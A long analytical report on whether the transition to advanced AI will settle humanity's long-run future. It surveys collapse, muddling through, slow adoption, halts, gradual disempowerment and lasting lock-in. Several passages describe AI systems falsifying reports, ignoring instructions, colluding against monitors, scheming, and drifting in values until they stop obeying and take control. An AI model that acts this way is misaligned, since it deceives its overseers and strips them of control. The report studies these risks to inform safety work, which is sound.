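People who knew why the first transition had failed would have a large advantage in a second. They might still have the old alignment research, and after a disaster that killed most of humanity, the risk would be hard to dismiss as hype. If recovery were slow, they might have lost both the research and any clear memory of the disaster. After a few thousand years, the event could have become a legend about wicked machines, which might make people cautious, but they wouldn't know what to check.

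Scarcity could raise or lower the risk. In Arepo's model, risk accrues each year, so slower progress is always bad because it leaves a civilisation in danger for longer. That assumption fits nuclear war, but the risk from an AI transition may depend more on how suddenly it happens. A society short of energy and chips would have to build AI gradually, which would give it more time to notice mistakes. The same shortages could therefore make a second AI transition safer but a nuclear war before it more likely, especially if old warheads remained.

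Much would also depend on who rebuilt. Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter on collapse and recovery in *How Worlds Collapse*, said in a comment on A Happier World's video that he thinks an unrecoverable collapse is unlikely, though it can't be ruled out. He considers it more important which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world, as they could be much worse than today's.

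If one group rebuilt industry a century before anyone else after a collapse, it could reach advanced AI with no rivals. It would be under no pressure to hurry, so it would be less likely to lose control of the AI. But nobody could stop it from using an obedient AI to rule everyone else. If the group had survived the collapse by conquest and slavery, successful alignment could make the values that accepted those practices permanent.

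## Muddling through: transformative AI without a decisive outcome

A collapse interrupts the AI transition by destroying the economy that was carrying it out. But the transition could also leave the future unsettled without a collapse. In this outcome, called muddling through, AI comes to do most of the work, research and decision-making, while people adapt and partly fix problems as they arise. The transition ends without a catastrophe, a winner or a lasting settlement.

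Success, in the sense of premise 4, produces good arrangements that last. People who muddle through may live just as well, but everything they rely on is provisional. Treaties come up for renewal, AI systems need monitoring, and the next election or AI model can change who is in charge.

Muddling through also differs from AI having little effect. *A Medium Scenario* (Lenthall-Cleary, Gaboriault and Lopez, 2025) sorts futures into "low" ones, where new AI changes little; "high" ones, where superintelligence brings utopia, dystopia or extinction; and "medium" ones, where AI has large effects but falls short of superintelligence. In the paper's medium story, companies have practically stopped hiring office workers by the summer of 2027, and many young people spend their days with artificial friends. Humans still do most AI research, because about 4 per cent of people are still cleverer than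 the best models.

Many cases of muddling through would be medium futures, but that classification depends on how capable AI becomes, not on whether anything becomes permanent. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think human-level AI is enough for lock-in, so a dictator might lock in a medium future. Several superintelligent systems, each obeying a different government, could leave the long-run future open.

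### Many powers with partly reliable AI

In one possible scenario for 2045, a dozen governments and a few hundred companies run AI systems that do most skilled work, and do it better than people. Now and then a system falsifies a report or ignores an instruction, but other AI systems catch most of these failures. No state is far enough ahead to give the others orders.

This arrangement works only if AI systems don't deceive the people overseeing them or collude with each other. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay whose author speaks for neither OpenAI nor Harvard, describes today's failures as "bounded misalignment". A model may cut corners on a task, or pursue it so eagerly that it breaks obvious rules, but it doesn't pretend to do the task while secretly working towards something else. One AI can therefore check another, and adding monitors catches more failures,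 which it wouldn't do if the monitors colluded. The author accepts that more capable models might start to scheme, and that tests for scheming get harder to design as models become better at recognising them.

Karnofsky thinks people could get through the AI transition without handling it well, which he calls "success without dignity". He says most successful ventures look like "dumpster fires" up close. He expects unreliable alignment methods, safety standards that companies can game, and some reckless people in even the best labs. Flawed measures could still work, just as a bednet full of holes can still keep someone from catching malaria. AI of roughly human level might be easy to align, partly because learning from human writing gives it a good grasp of what a supervisor is hoping for. Aligned systems could then greatly outnumber misaligned ones. With their help, people might find an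 alignment method that works for more advanced AI, convince governments that such AI is dangerous, or repair security flaws faster than attackers find them.

Karnofsky's argument here is about survival, since by success he means avoiding AI takeover. He also thinks that once aligned human-level AI exists, the world will change so much that almost every outcome should be considered possible. Avoiding a takeover through luck would not determine what people did next.

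Lovre, in *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction*, objects to the idea that the future will be worth either almost nothing or almost everything. Lovre expects it to look more like the present, a compromise among many parties, for these reasons:

- Weaker AI will probably have made the world more resilient before anyone builds a superintelligence that could disempower humanity.
- AI abilities are uneven, so a superhuman mathematician may be ordinary in other respects.
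- Trading with AIs may be easier than people often suppose.
- Even if alignment is easy, humanity may not use it for anything as ambitious as coherent extrapolated volition, in which AI works out what people would want if they were wiser and better informed.

Lovre calls this list quick and dirty, and each item needs much more support. Even if all the items are correct, they mainly count against premise 2, which allows only catastrophe or success. They are weaker evidence against the idea that the transition settles the long-run future, because a mediocre future can be just as settled as an excellent one.

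Suppose that before the transition, the value of the future is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the parties write their compromise into treaties that AI systems enforce forever, a well-informed observer may be able to work out the value as soon as they sign. The transition has then settled nearly all the variance. If every generation renegotiates the compromise and the observer can't predict the results, the transition has settled very little. Only the second case is muddling through, even though the spread of possible values is the same in both.

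With many powers and no permanent treaty, the balance between them can shift whenever somebody builds a better model or a new chip factory. Different values survive because each party gives its own values to its AI systems. Nobody has yet claimed the resources of space, but nobody has the authority to stop a party that tries.

The future can also stay open in a world that gets steadily worse. *It's 2030 and we fucked up* includes a category called the "hot mess", in which AI turns out very badly without any single cause. Its author guesses that a bad transition would most likely be of this kind, and compares it to the First World War, which nobody intended to become a four-year global conflict. In one example, voters blame AI for job losses and data centre construction slows. Companies keep their scarce computing power for their richest customers. After terrorists use AI in an attack, the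 US government restricts all new models, but labs and security agencies go on using them in private. China begins a secret programme of its own. The world muddles through in this way until one side believes it has a temporary advantage and feels tempted to strike first.

### Powerful AI that spreads slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world over decades, much as electricity did. They set out this view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which has become the best-known alternative to the expectation of imminent superintelligence. *Lab vs. Life* lists the four steps in their account:

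- invention, such as a new way to train models;
- innovation, when companies turn the invention into products;
- adoption by individuals and firms;
- diffusion, when organisations, laws and habits change to make use of it.

Later steps depend on earlier ones, and each has its own speed limits. In this world, a model that diagnosed illness better than any specialist might appear in 2028 but not transform an ordinary hospital until 2045, after courts, insurers and medical schools had adjusted to it. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) gives the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. They argue that such obstacles lie outside AI systems, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. They also think people can keep AI under control without first aligning it, and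 that this doesn't look especially hard.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect even "normal" AI to have profound effects, some of which nobody will foresee, but they think people will have many chances to shape them. While AI spreads this slowly, power can keep changing hands through elections, markets and wars, and values can keep changing through argument and habit. Large-scale settlement of space would have to wait for robots and factories, which spread more slowly than software.

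They don't say where this ends. They observe that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about industrial society but could not have predicted computers. Their view is therefore a reason to expect a long transition during which the future stays open, but it leaves uncertain whether the future will still be open at the end.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims. The group also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems build ever more powerful successors. Its members expect AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, and they think the boldest users will set the pace.

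Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. The AI Futures Project replies that professionals started using chatbots without waiting for institutions to approve them, and cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. The two figures are so far apart that they probably measure different things.

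The more important part of the reply is that a fast transition needs only AI labs, governments and armed forces to adopt AI early. Labs face few regulations and already know how to use AI. If they used it to build superintelligence, they could use that to overcome other obstacles, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape.

The AI Futures Project also questions whether learning from the real world has to be slow. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, but teenagers learn to drive in a few months. The delay may come from how much data AI systems have needed so far, which could change. The project grants that industry will be harder, especially where companies have to build robots and refit factories.

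A critic who makes several of the same points in *AI is not normal technology* (2026) thinks the original essay is popular mainly because people, including the critic, would like it to be true. Even if that is so, it isn't evidence that the essay is wrong.

As of late 2026, the evidence on what AI can do favours the AI Futures Project. According to *It's 2030 and we fucked up*, an OpenAI model had refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry by July. Even a summary of the model's reasoning ran to 125 pages, and the essay takes this as a clear sign that the model could make and carry out long plans. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) describes critical flaws that frontier AI systems had found in the internet's core infrastructure, disclosed in a wave that some call "Black October". Those flaws became urgent as soon as AI could find them, and no hospital or court had to change how it worked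 for that to happen.

The evidence on the economy favours Narayanan and Kapoor. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), estimates that building data centres has raised US output by about 0.3 per cent, and calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". Medicine is still adopting AI carefully. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that the state now lets an AI prescribe for acne, but only from a short list of topical treatments. A doctor must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients.

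This is consistent with both views. Narayanan and Kapoor had already said in their guide that no new breakthrough should count as evidence against their view, because they predict slow effects, not slow progress. The AI Futures Project expects the decisive changes to happen inside a few organisations before they appear in national statistics. The two sides disagree most about whether a lab or an army could turn a large lead in AI directly into power over everyone else before other institutions adapted. Nobody has done this so far. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, and that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong about nearly everything.

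### A deliberate halt or ceiling

People could also stop partway through the transition. They might keep AI that already does much of the world's work but refuse to build anything stronger, or stop earlier, while humans still do most of the work.

In *How humanity could survive the AI crisis*, the mathematician Haggstrom names three ways to avoid destruction by AI: a technical obstacle, unexpectedly easy alignment, and a moratorium that lasts indefinitely or until someone can guarantee safety. These might also work in combination. For example, a technical obstacle might delay superintelligence until 2070, and researchers might solve a moderately difficult alignment problem by then.

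Haggstrom would keep AI development paused even after researchers had solved alignment, until people had thought about the concentration of power, the gradual loss of human influence, and whether life could keep its meaning if AI did everything. Such a moratorium would deliberately keep questions open that a quick success might settle.

**The OpenAI proposal.** On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, called for shared limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They made two proposals:

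- There should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people".
- Before passing each new threshold of capability, a lab should have to show that its safeguards are good enough.

Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable themselves. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding, which gives them a reason to keep some limit even if alignment were solved.

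A ceiling needs a measure. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed perplexity, as reported by Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a text has *N* words, and the model gave the *i*-th word a probability of *pᵢ* before seeing it, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ).

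A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If it gives each a probability of one in five, its perplexity is 5, so lower perplexity means better prediction. Labs could agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they had met the safety conditions.

Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also warned that a perplexity limit would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well. Two models could predict text equally well even though one had learned to carry out month-long projects, so a lab that had reached the limit could keep making its models more powerful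 without breaking the agreement.

Downes (2026), in a commentary that shares the proposal's title, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is fair if the labs can raise the ceiling whenever they like. If somebody else has to accept their evidence first, each threshold could cause a real delay. Either way, Altman and Brockman want to control the pace of AI development, not end it. Kanchwala, in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, reports that Altman had said in September that pacing AI doesn't mean stopping innovation.

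Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but it has not become law. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and set up a Department of Artificial Intelligence. A worldwide halt would need other countries to do the same.

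How much of the AI transition a halt would stop depends on which activities it covers. *It's 2030 and we fucked up* distinguishes six things that a "pause" might cover, from training larger models to running the ones that already exist. If governments banned only new models, companies could keep deploying existing ones, and the transition might continue in workplaces long after labs stopped developing new models. Companies might compete harder for customers before the ban ended.

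A halt can also do more to determine who holds power than its supporters intend. It could protect the labs that were ahead when it began, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty protected the position of countries that had already tested nuclear weapons. Inspectors would also need considerable powers, partly because a lab might disguise training a new model as running an old one. But rules can also spread power. *AI 2040 Plan A*, a later proposal from the AI Futures Project, calls for complete transparency about research and wide access to AI.

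A halt would leave open which values shape the future, unless the people enforcing it used their position to impose their own. The future of space would probably remain open too, since weaker AI would make large settlements slower to build. But a limit on how intelligent AI can be doesn't limit the number of machines, and AI well below superintelligence might still be able to run mines and factories on other worlds. A halt would therefore not by itself stop somebody from claiming those worlds.

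### Survival stories and what they settle

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) starts from a simple argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives only if one of these premises is false, and each way that could happen is a "survival story". The first premise is false if AI hits a technical barrier or people ban further progress. The second is false if the goals of powerful AIs keep them from destroying humanity, or if people can detect and disable the dangerous ones.

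Cappelen and colleagues use "survival" in a limited sense. They consider a period of a few thousand years, which is very short for longtermists. They also count humanity as surviving if AIs take political control but leave people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. Under this report's definition, that would be an AI takeover, and it could settle nearly everything about the long-run future.

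**Technical plateau.** In this scenario, scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough to threaten humanity, whether by itself or in the hands of terrorists. Cappelen and colleagues point out that the barrier would have to come early, because millions of human-level AIs in charge of the economy and weapons could be dangerous even without superintelligence. A plateau low enough to be safe would probably also prevent lock-in, because AI would be too weak to provide the loyal workforce that permanent rule requires. Humanity would avoid destruction and the long-run future would remain largely unsettled, though AI might then be too weak to bring about an AI transition at all.

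In a **cultural plateau**, humanity bans AI above a certain level, machine learning altogether, or, in the most extreme version, even programming languages. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that people might agree to this after moral reflection, after a series of accidents, or because AI systems had persuaded them. Powerful decision-makers might also ban further AI to protect an order that favours them. A widespread taboo, like the one against human cloning, would leave most other questions open. Rulers who banned AI to protect themselves might keep existing systems for their own use, which would be a first step towards making their rule permanent.

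**Alignment.** Humanity can survive even if powerful AIs don't care about it, as long as their goals give them no reason to destroy it. They might be interested only in mathematics, or they might leave to explore space. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that AI development would stop there, since AIs that flew away would be no use to the labs, which would go back to work on new ones. But the departing AIs could already have claimed other star systems, leaving people to decide the future of the Earth but of almost nothing beyond it. In another version, AIs rule the Earth and keep humans in something like a wildlife refuge, alive but with hardly anything to decide.

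AIs with better intentions would not necessarily do more to settle the long-run future. If they did whatever their users asked, the future would stay open for as long as the users disagreed and none could defeat the rest. The AIs might settle it within a few years if they all worked towards one fixed idea of a good society.

**Oversight.** People build powerful AIs, some of them misaligned, but always catch and disable the dangerous ones in time. Of the four stories, this one is closest to the world of many powers and imperfect AI. Each success prevents one disaster but changes nothing else, so the long-run future stays open. It also stays dangerous, because people have to succeed again with the next system. Whether they could keep doing so for thousands of years is a separate question.

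Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. An AI could be brilliant and still have little power because nobody had given it control of a bank, a factory or an army. In the world they describe, humanity would be safe from such an AI, at least for a while, because thousands of separate institutions had been slow to hand over control, rather than because a scientific barrier or a law had stopped its development. Any of these institutions could later hand over control, and some would have strong commercial reasons to do so.

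## Does muddling through last, or only delay a decision?

Someone who defends the either-way premise can accept that the AI transition might end without a winner and still think this hardly matters. A world that muddles through relies on treaties, monitoring and elections, and one of these may eventually fail irreversibly. If that happens soon, the transition will still have settled the long-run future, but slightly later. This is the strongest defence of the premise because it works even if muddling through is the most likely outcome.

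If something has a fixed chance *p* each year of settling the future, the chance that the future is still open after *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the decision tends to come later when *p* is smaller.

| Chance of settling | Open after 100 years | Open after 1,000 years | Open after 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 13% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 0.1% a year | 90% | 37% | practically 0 |
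| 0.001% a year | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 5% a year for 20 years, then 0.1% | 33% | 13% | practically 0 |

If unresolved worlds settled at a rate of 2 per cent a year, half would settle within about 34 years, while many people who had lived through the transition were still alive. At 0.1 per cent, it would take nearly 700 years for half to settle. The shorter delay hardly weakens the either-way premise, but the longer one would leave the decision to people whose institutions may have little in common with those of the transition. The defence therefore needs a mechanism that works within decades.

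### Losing influence without a revolt

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humans could lose control of their civilisation even if no AI ever tries to seize it. Societies serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because societies can't run without them. Workers have received about 60 per cent of American output for over a century, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending, so companies have to employ people and sell to them. Governments need taxpayers, and they need soldiers, who might refuse an order. Even a harmful ideology needs living followers, which limits how much it can harm them.

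AI could remove all of these limits. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. People might keep voting and even get richer while a shrinking share of the economy responded to what they wanted. In a worse case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy.

A government could tax the AI companies and share out the money, but citizens would still be in a weak position because they would depend on a state that no longer needed them. The companies could also use their wealth to change policy and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

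A simple bargaining model shows when mutual need stops protecting people. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, supposes that AI makes resources in human hands *s* times as productive. People then need a share of 1/*s* of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI. Let *θ* be how productive AI would be without human help, as a fraction of its full productivity, and let *x̄* be the share of resources people need in order to provide that help. If AI doesn't care about humans at all, a deal can leave both sides better off than they would be without each other only if

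θ < 1 − max(x̄, 1/s).

If *s* is 10 and *x̄* is 20 per cent, such a deal is possible until AI can reach 80 per cent of full productivity alone. Greater capability makes no difference by itself, because the formula includes AI's independence but not its capability. Once AI is fully independent, people can secure a deal this good only if they can credibly threaten to destroy more than a tenth of what it could produce. Mohseni assumes that more capable AI will be more independent and easier to protect from such threats. If new kinds of work for humans keep appearing, AI might never stop depending on people.

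There is a little evidence about individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, found assistants writing complete scripts for personal decisions, which users appeared to follow word for word. In data from user feedback, conversations with the potential for disempowerment became more common over time, though it is unclear why. These findings don't show that citizens are losing leverage over the state, because a state can still depend on people's taxes even if they take bad advice from chatbots.

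The weakest step in the argument is the one from losing influence to losing it forever. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and will never again have a realistic way to restore it, so dependence on AI isn't enough. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that police forces run by AI could predict and stop any serious protest, which would remove one way to regain influence, but they also think people can still prevent disempowerment. If humans did lose all influence, AI-run companies and states might keep competing, with nobody able to forecast what they would do with the future.

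### A smooth start in a finite solar system

A second argument starts from mostly optimistic assumptions: the first advanced AI systems are fairly kind, defences work, and the many powers sharing the solar system agree to leave the Earth to humans. But it also assumes that nobody has fully solved alignment or has the authority to stop a group of AIs from expanding. Digital minds can copy and edit themselves, so the groups most inclined to expand soon hold most of the resources. Once they have claimed everything within reach, any group that spends energy on protecting slower beings falls behind its rivals. Ordinary humans die out, or change themselves so much to keep up that little of their humanity is left. This might take only decades, because very fast-thinking AIs could go through thousands of years of their own history in that time. On this view, only near-perfect safeguards, built early,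 would prevent this outcome.

Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* calls a future of this general kind evolutionary, meaning that competition drives the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. Farming may be a precedent. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Farming spread almost everywhere without anyone deciding that it should.

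Three things could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong cooperation between separate powers, or a large advantage for defenders, which would let each power ignore its rivals. Assadi argues that anyone who dismisses the possibility of such a future must be confident that at least one of these will exist. To put its chance below 1 per cent, they would need to be nearly 80 per cent confident in each, supposing the others had failed.

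This counts against expecting the future to stay open. Competition may settle it if nothing intervenes, but a world government, a permanent treaty, or a defensive advantage that preserved the first division of territory could also settle it.

The timing is much less certain than the direction. The Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much energy as people now use. If energy use grew by 2 per cent a year, it would take about 1,500 years to match the Sun's output. At 30 per cent it would take 117 years, and if it doubled every year, 44. So the solar system could be fully claimed within decades only if mines, factories and spacecraft multiplied extraordinarily fast, and fast thinking doesn't guarantee fast construction. Rivals could fight over the Earth much sooner, though farming took thousands of years to displace hunting and gathering.

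AIs clever enough to dominate the solar system should also foresee the race, and those that cared about anything besides expansion would have a reason to agree to stop it. They would need to make that agreement while they were still strong enough to enforce it.

### Values that drift after a good start

Human control could also end after alignment had apparently succeeded. In one scenario, AI takes over nearly all work within about a decade, and people retire but keep their official titles. The AI systems follow human wishes closely, though not perfectly. Their values then shift as their surroundings and culture change, until they decide that different rules would be better and stop obeying. They need not have deceived anyone at the start, and by then people have already given them all the real power.

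Mohseni's model shows how selection could push values in this direction. If AI variants that keep more resources for themselves spread faster, alignment lasts only while somebody reliably penalises the misaligned ones, such as an inspector who shuts them down or customers who stop using them. If one AI system in a million were misaligned, and such systems multiplied 5 per cent faster each month than the others, they would make up half of all systems in about 24 years. If inspectors found and removed 5 per cent of them every month, the misaligned systems would slowly disappear instead.

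Competition is the best explanation for why well-aligned AIs might let their values drift. An AI that tried to do what people would want after careful thought would have a reason to look for changes in its own values, and a rich society could afford to compare its AIs with stored originals. But an AI that doesn't mind what its successors value can redesign itself without checking their values, so it may outgrow more careful rivals. And a company that skips the checks saves money while everyone shares the risk.

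Drift is therefore a serious threat to human control where competition is fierce. But it is a poor reason to call the future settled, because how good the future will be remains undecided while the aims of the most powerful AIs keep changing.

### A temporary lead made permanent

The most direct route to a settled future is for somebody to get ahead and then refuse to give up the lead. Forethought points out that nearly everyone with power has a reason to keep it, because power helps them protect whatever they value. Giving it up might seem irresponsible if a fascist movement could win it later. Longer lives would add a selfish motive, since a ruler who expected to live another thousand years would benefit from staying in office throughout. Ordinary safety policy would help rulers keep power, because surveillance meant to catch people making biological weapons would also catch people organising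 against the government. Rulers could also use short-lived control to secure longer control, as in MacAskill's escape-velocity case.

AI could also make leads larger. If two countries grow at the same steady rate, one that starts 10 per cent ahead stays 10 per cent ahead. But if each country's growth rate rises in proportion to its size, as it might when AI does the research that improves AI, a country that starts 10 per cent ahead will be 11 times as large as its rival by the time the leader has grown a hundredfold.

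Leading countries have not always been able or willing to use such an advantage. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own. By Assadi's figures, the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1 to 15 per cent of world output, which made it a leading power but not a world government. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and artillery give it far more influence than its economy alone would. A country falling behind may also act before it is too late, because a rival whose power is growing can't credibly promise to keep to today's terms.

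Still, in a world that muddles through, powers would probably gain a serious lead many times, and only one of them has to make its lead permanent to settle the future. If some power gained such a lead every five years and turned it into permanent rule one time in ten, the chance of the future being settled would be about 2 per cent a year. With a lead every ten years and a one-in-a-hundred chance of permanent rule, it would be 0.1 per cent, though nobody has good evidence for either pair of figures.

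### What might keep the future open

Societies often notice slow failures and correct them. *Why do we need social singularity?* objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include the feedback that would make it worse but leave out the resistance it would provoke. American screenwriters have already gone on strike for limits on AI, and many workers whose jobs are now at risk are skilled professionals who may be good at organising. Disempowerment is also unlikely to happen in the same way and at the same speed in the United States, the European Union and China, because their institutions are so different.

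This is a good reason to doubt that human influence will fade quietly everywhere. It's a weaker reason to expect the long-run future to stay undecided, because resistance can fail or end in a lasting victory. The English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812 did not stop the power loom. A conflict between people who profit from AI and people who have lost their livelihoods to it could leave either side in control of the AI systems.

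Governments limited the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, but they would have to give up much more to restrict AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect countries that restrict it to lose ground to those that don't. They see limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps, and also want better ways to strengthen human influence, such as AI delegates that argue for people's interests. These reforms are easiest while governments and companies still need people, so decades of successful muddling through could be wasted if nobody uses that time to prepare.

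A balance of power could also prevent a final settlement for a long time. Hunter-gatherers on remote islands kept their way of life for thousands of years after farming had spread across the continents, because farmers couldn't reach them. Castles and trenches also gave defenders an advantage, but only until attackers found ways to overcome them. The future stays open only if the balance is strong enough to prevent conquest but can still change.

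A balance of power can prevent conquest and still leave the world in danger. Competing powers have reason to skimp on safety, and if new weapons favour attackers, a small group or a badly controlled AI could start a catastrophe that no defender could stop. Each year of muddling through would then carry some risk of ending in extinction.

AI might make agreement easier. The First World War might not have happened if the leaders of Germany, Russia and Austria had realised that they were starting a total war, and AI advisers could make such misjudgements rarer. Even when two countries agree that one would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, they may fail to divide the disputed territory, because the stronger one could use its new land to demand more. As possible remedies, Assadi considers deposits that a country forfeits if it breaks a treaty, and robots that both sides build together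 to enforce one. But a shared machine is hard to trust. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to write software for inspecting nuclear warheads that appeared to work correctly but secretly accepted fakes. The winning program could accept an object containing very little nuclear material.

Better forecasting and bargaining would make it less likely that a war or a blunder settled the future by accident. Kulveit and colleagues recommend tools such as conditional prediction markets, in which people bet on what would happen if a policy were adopted. Such tools might reveal a loss of human influence while there was still time to act. But the same abilities would help governments write treaties that never expire. Whether these abilities kept later choices open would depend on whether the parties wanted to be able to change their minds.

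### How far past upheaval is a guide

People have often hoped for a single world state. Assadi cites some medieval Christians, some of the first Muslims and, much later, the Marxist-Leninists. No state has ever ruled the whole world. This record is good reason to be suspicious of anyone who predicts a final order within decades.

Forethought replies that a long history of change doesn't show that change will continue. A roulette wheel is unpredictable while it spins, but the ball always comes to rest. The comparison holds only if something in society can bring change to a stop, as friction stops the ball, and Forethought suggests several possibilities. Rulers might stop dying and be able to choose the values of the next generation. There might also be no important inventions left to make, and no foreign powers able to interfere.

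These candidates affect different parts of the historical record. People have often tried to make their power or beliefs permanent, and AI gives us little reason to think they will stop. They have failed, but whether we should expect the same in future depends on why. Mary I of England burned Protestants at the stake, and a few years later her successor Elizabeth I outlawed the Catholic Mass. A ruler who didn't die, or who could design a successor, would have avoided that reversal. Regimes that fell to foreign armies or were overtaken by new technology are better evidence that such attempts will keep failing, because a world that is muddling through has rival powers and, at least at first, a great deal of new technology.

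So the record is a fairly good guide to the early decades of an unresolved world but a poor guide to what happens after invention slows. Assadi reaches a similar conclusion by considering competition. Technology now changes so fast that conditions shift before competition has had much time to favour the institutions best suited to them. If technology stopped changing, the most competitive arrangements could spread and stay. AI might bring technology to that point within a lifetime by compressing centuries of research into a few decades. If experiments, factories and institutions hold progress back, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, that point could be many centuries away.

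The future is much less likely to stay open for millions of years than for a few centuries. For a world to have an even chance of staying open for a million years, its chance of settling would have to be below about one in 1.4 million a year, and nothing about muddling through gives reason to expect a chance that low. But the arguments for a quick settlement don't establish a rate of 2 per cent a year either. It is easier to imagine humans losing control within decades than the value of the whole future being settled in that time, because settling it also requires the aims of whoever wins to stop changing.

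As with the risk facing a good civilisation, uncertainty about the rate makes long delays more likely than the average rate would suggest. Someone who thought annual rates of 2 per cent and 0.1 per cent were equally likely would give the future a 52 per cent chance of still being open after a century. If it was still open then, they should be 87 per cent confident in the lower rate and think the future more likely than not to stay open for another 500 years.

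## How likely are unresolved outcomes?

The yearly rates of settling used so far were only illustrations. Researchers have published many estimates of how the AI transition might end, but nearly all give the probability of a catastrophe. Only MacAskill's estimate is directly about how much of the future will still be undecided.

### What MacAskill's estimate implies

MacAskill estimated for Forethought that the variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. His estimate implies that those two account for less than a sixth of today's variance, and that about two thirds of it will, on average, remain in 2100.

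An average of two thirds of the variance remaining is consistent with different probabilities of an unresolved outcome, in which most of the variance remains. If there is a one-in-three chance that somebody settles everything and a two-in-three chance that nobody settles anything, the probability is 67 per cent. If every possible course of the century settles exactly a third, it is 100 per cent. The probability could be as low as one in three, if half of the variance remained in two thirds of cases and all of it in the rest. Assuming that no outcome leaves the future more uncertain than it is now, MacAskill's estimate therefore implies at least a one-in-three chance that the long-run future will be mostly undecided at the end of the century.

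In some of those cases, the AI transition won't have happened yet. The forecast MacAskill cites gives a 10 per cent chance of no AGI by 2100. If nothing is settled without AGI, the average share of variance remaining in the other cases is (2/3 − 0.1)/0.9, or 63 per cent. So late AGI explains very little of the variance he expects to remain.

MacAskill could think extinction and AI disempowerment fairly likely and still give them a small share of the variance. In the earlier example with Forethought's five-factor model, a 40 per cent chance of a worthless future accounted for only 11 per cent of the variance, so someone who thought a worthless future that likely could still accept his figures. But if they valued every success at around 0.9, as in the earlier two-outcome example, a worthless future would account for less than a sixth of the variance only if they put its chance below about 0.25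 per cent.

So the estimate combines a forecast with a contested view about value. It is also MacAskill's own judgement, and he says he isn't confident that the events he has in mind will happen.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI venues four times since 2016. In October 2023, 2,778 of them answered, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reported the results two years later. The group ran another wave in 2024. In AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, described those results as "coming soon".

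The 2023 survey asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Random groups of respondents saw different versions of the question. The median answer was 5 per cent for a version with no time limit and for one limited to the next hundred years. It was 10 per cent for a version that named humans' inability to control AI as the cause.

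This wording makes respondents judge both whether humans will lose power and whether they will lose it for good. A researcher who answers 5 per cent may think a takeover very unlikely. Another may give the same answer because they think a takeover quite likely but expect most takeovers to end. The two would disagree sharply about how likely unresolved outcomes are.

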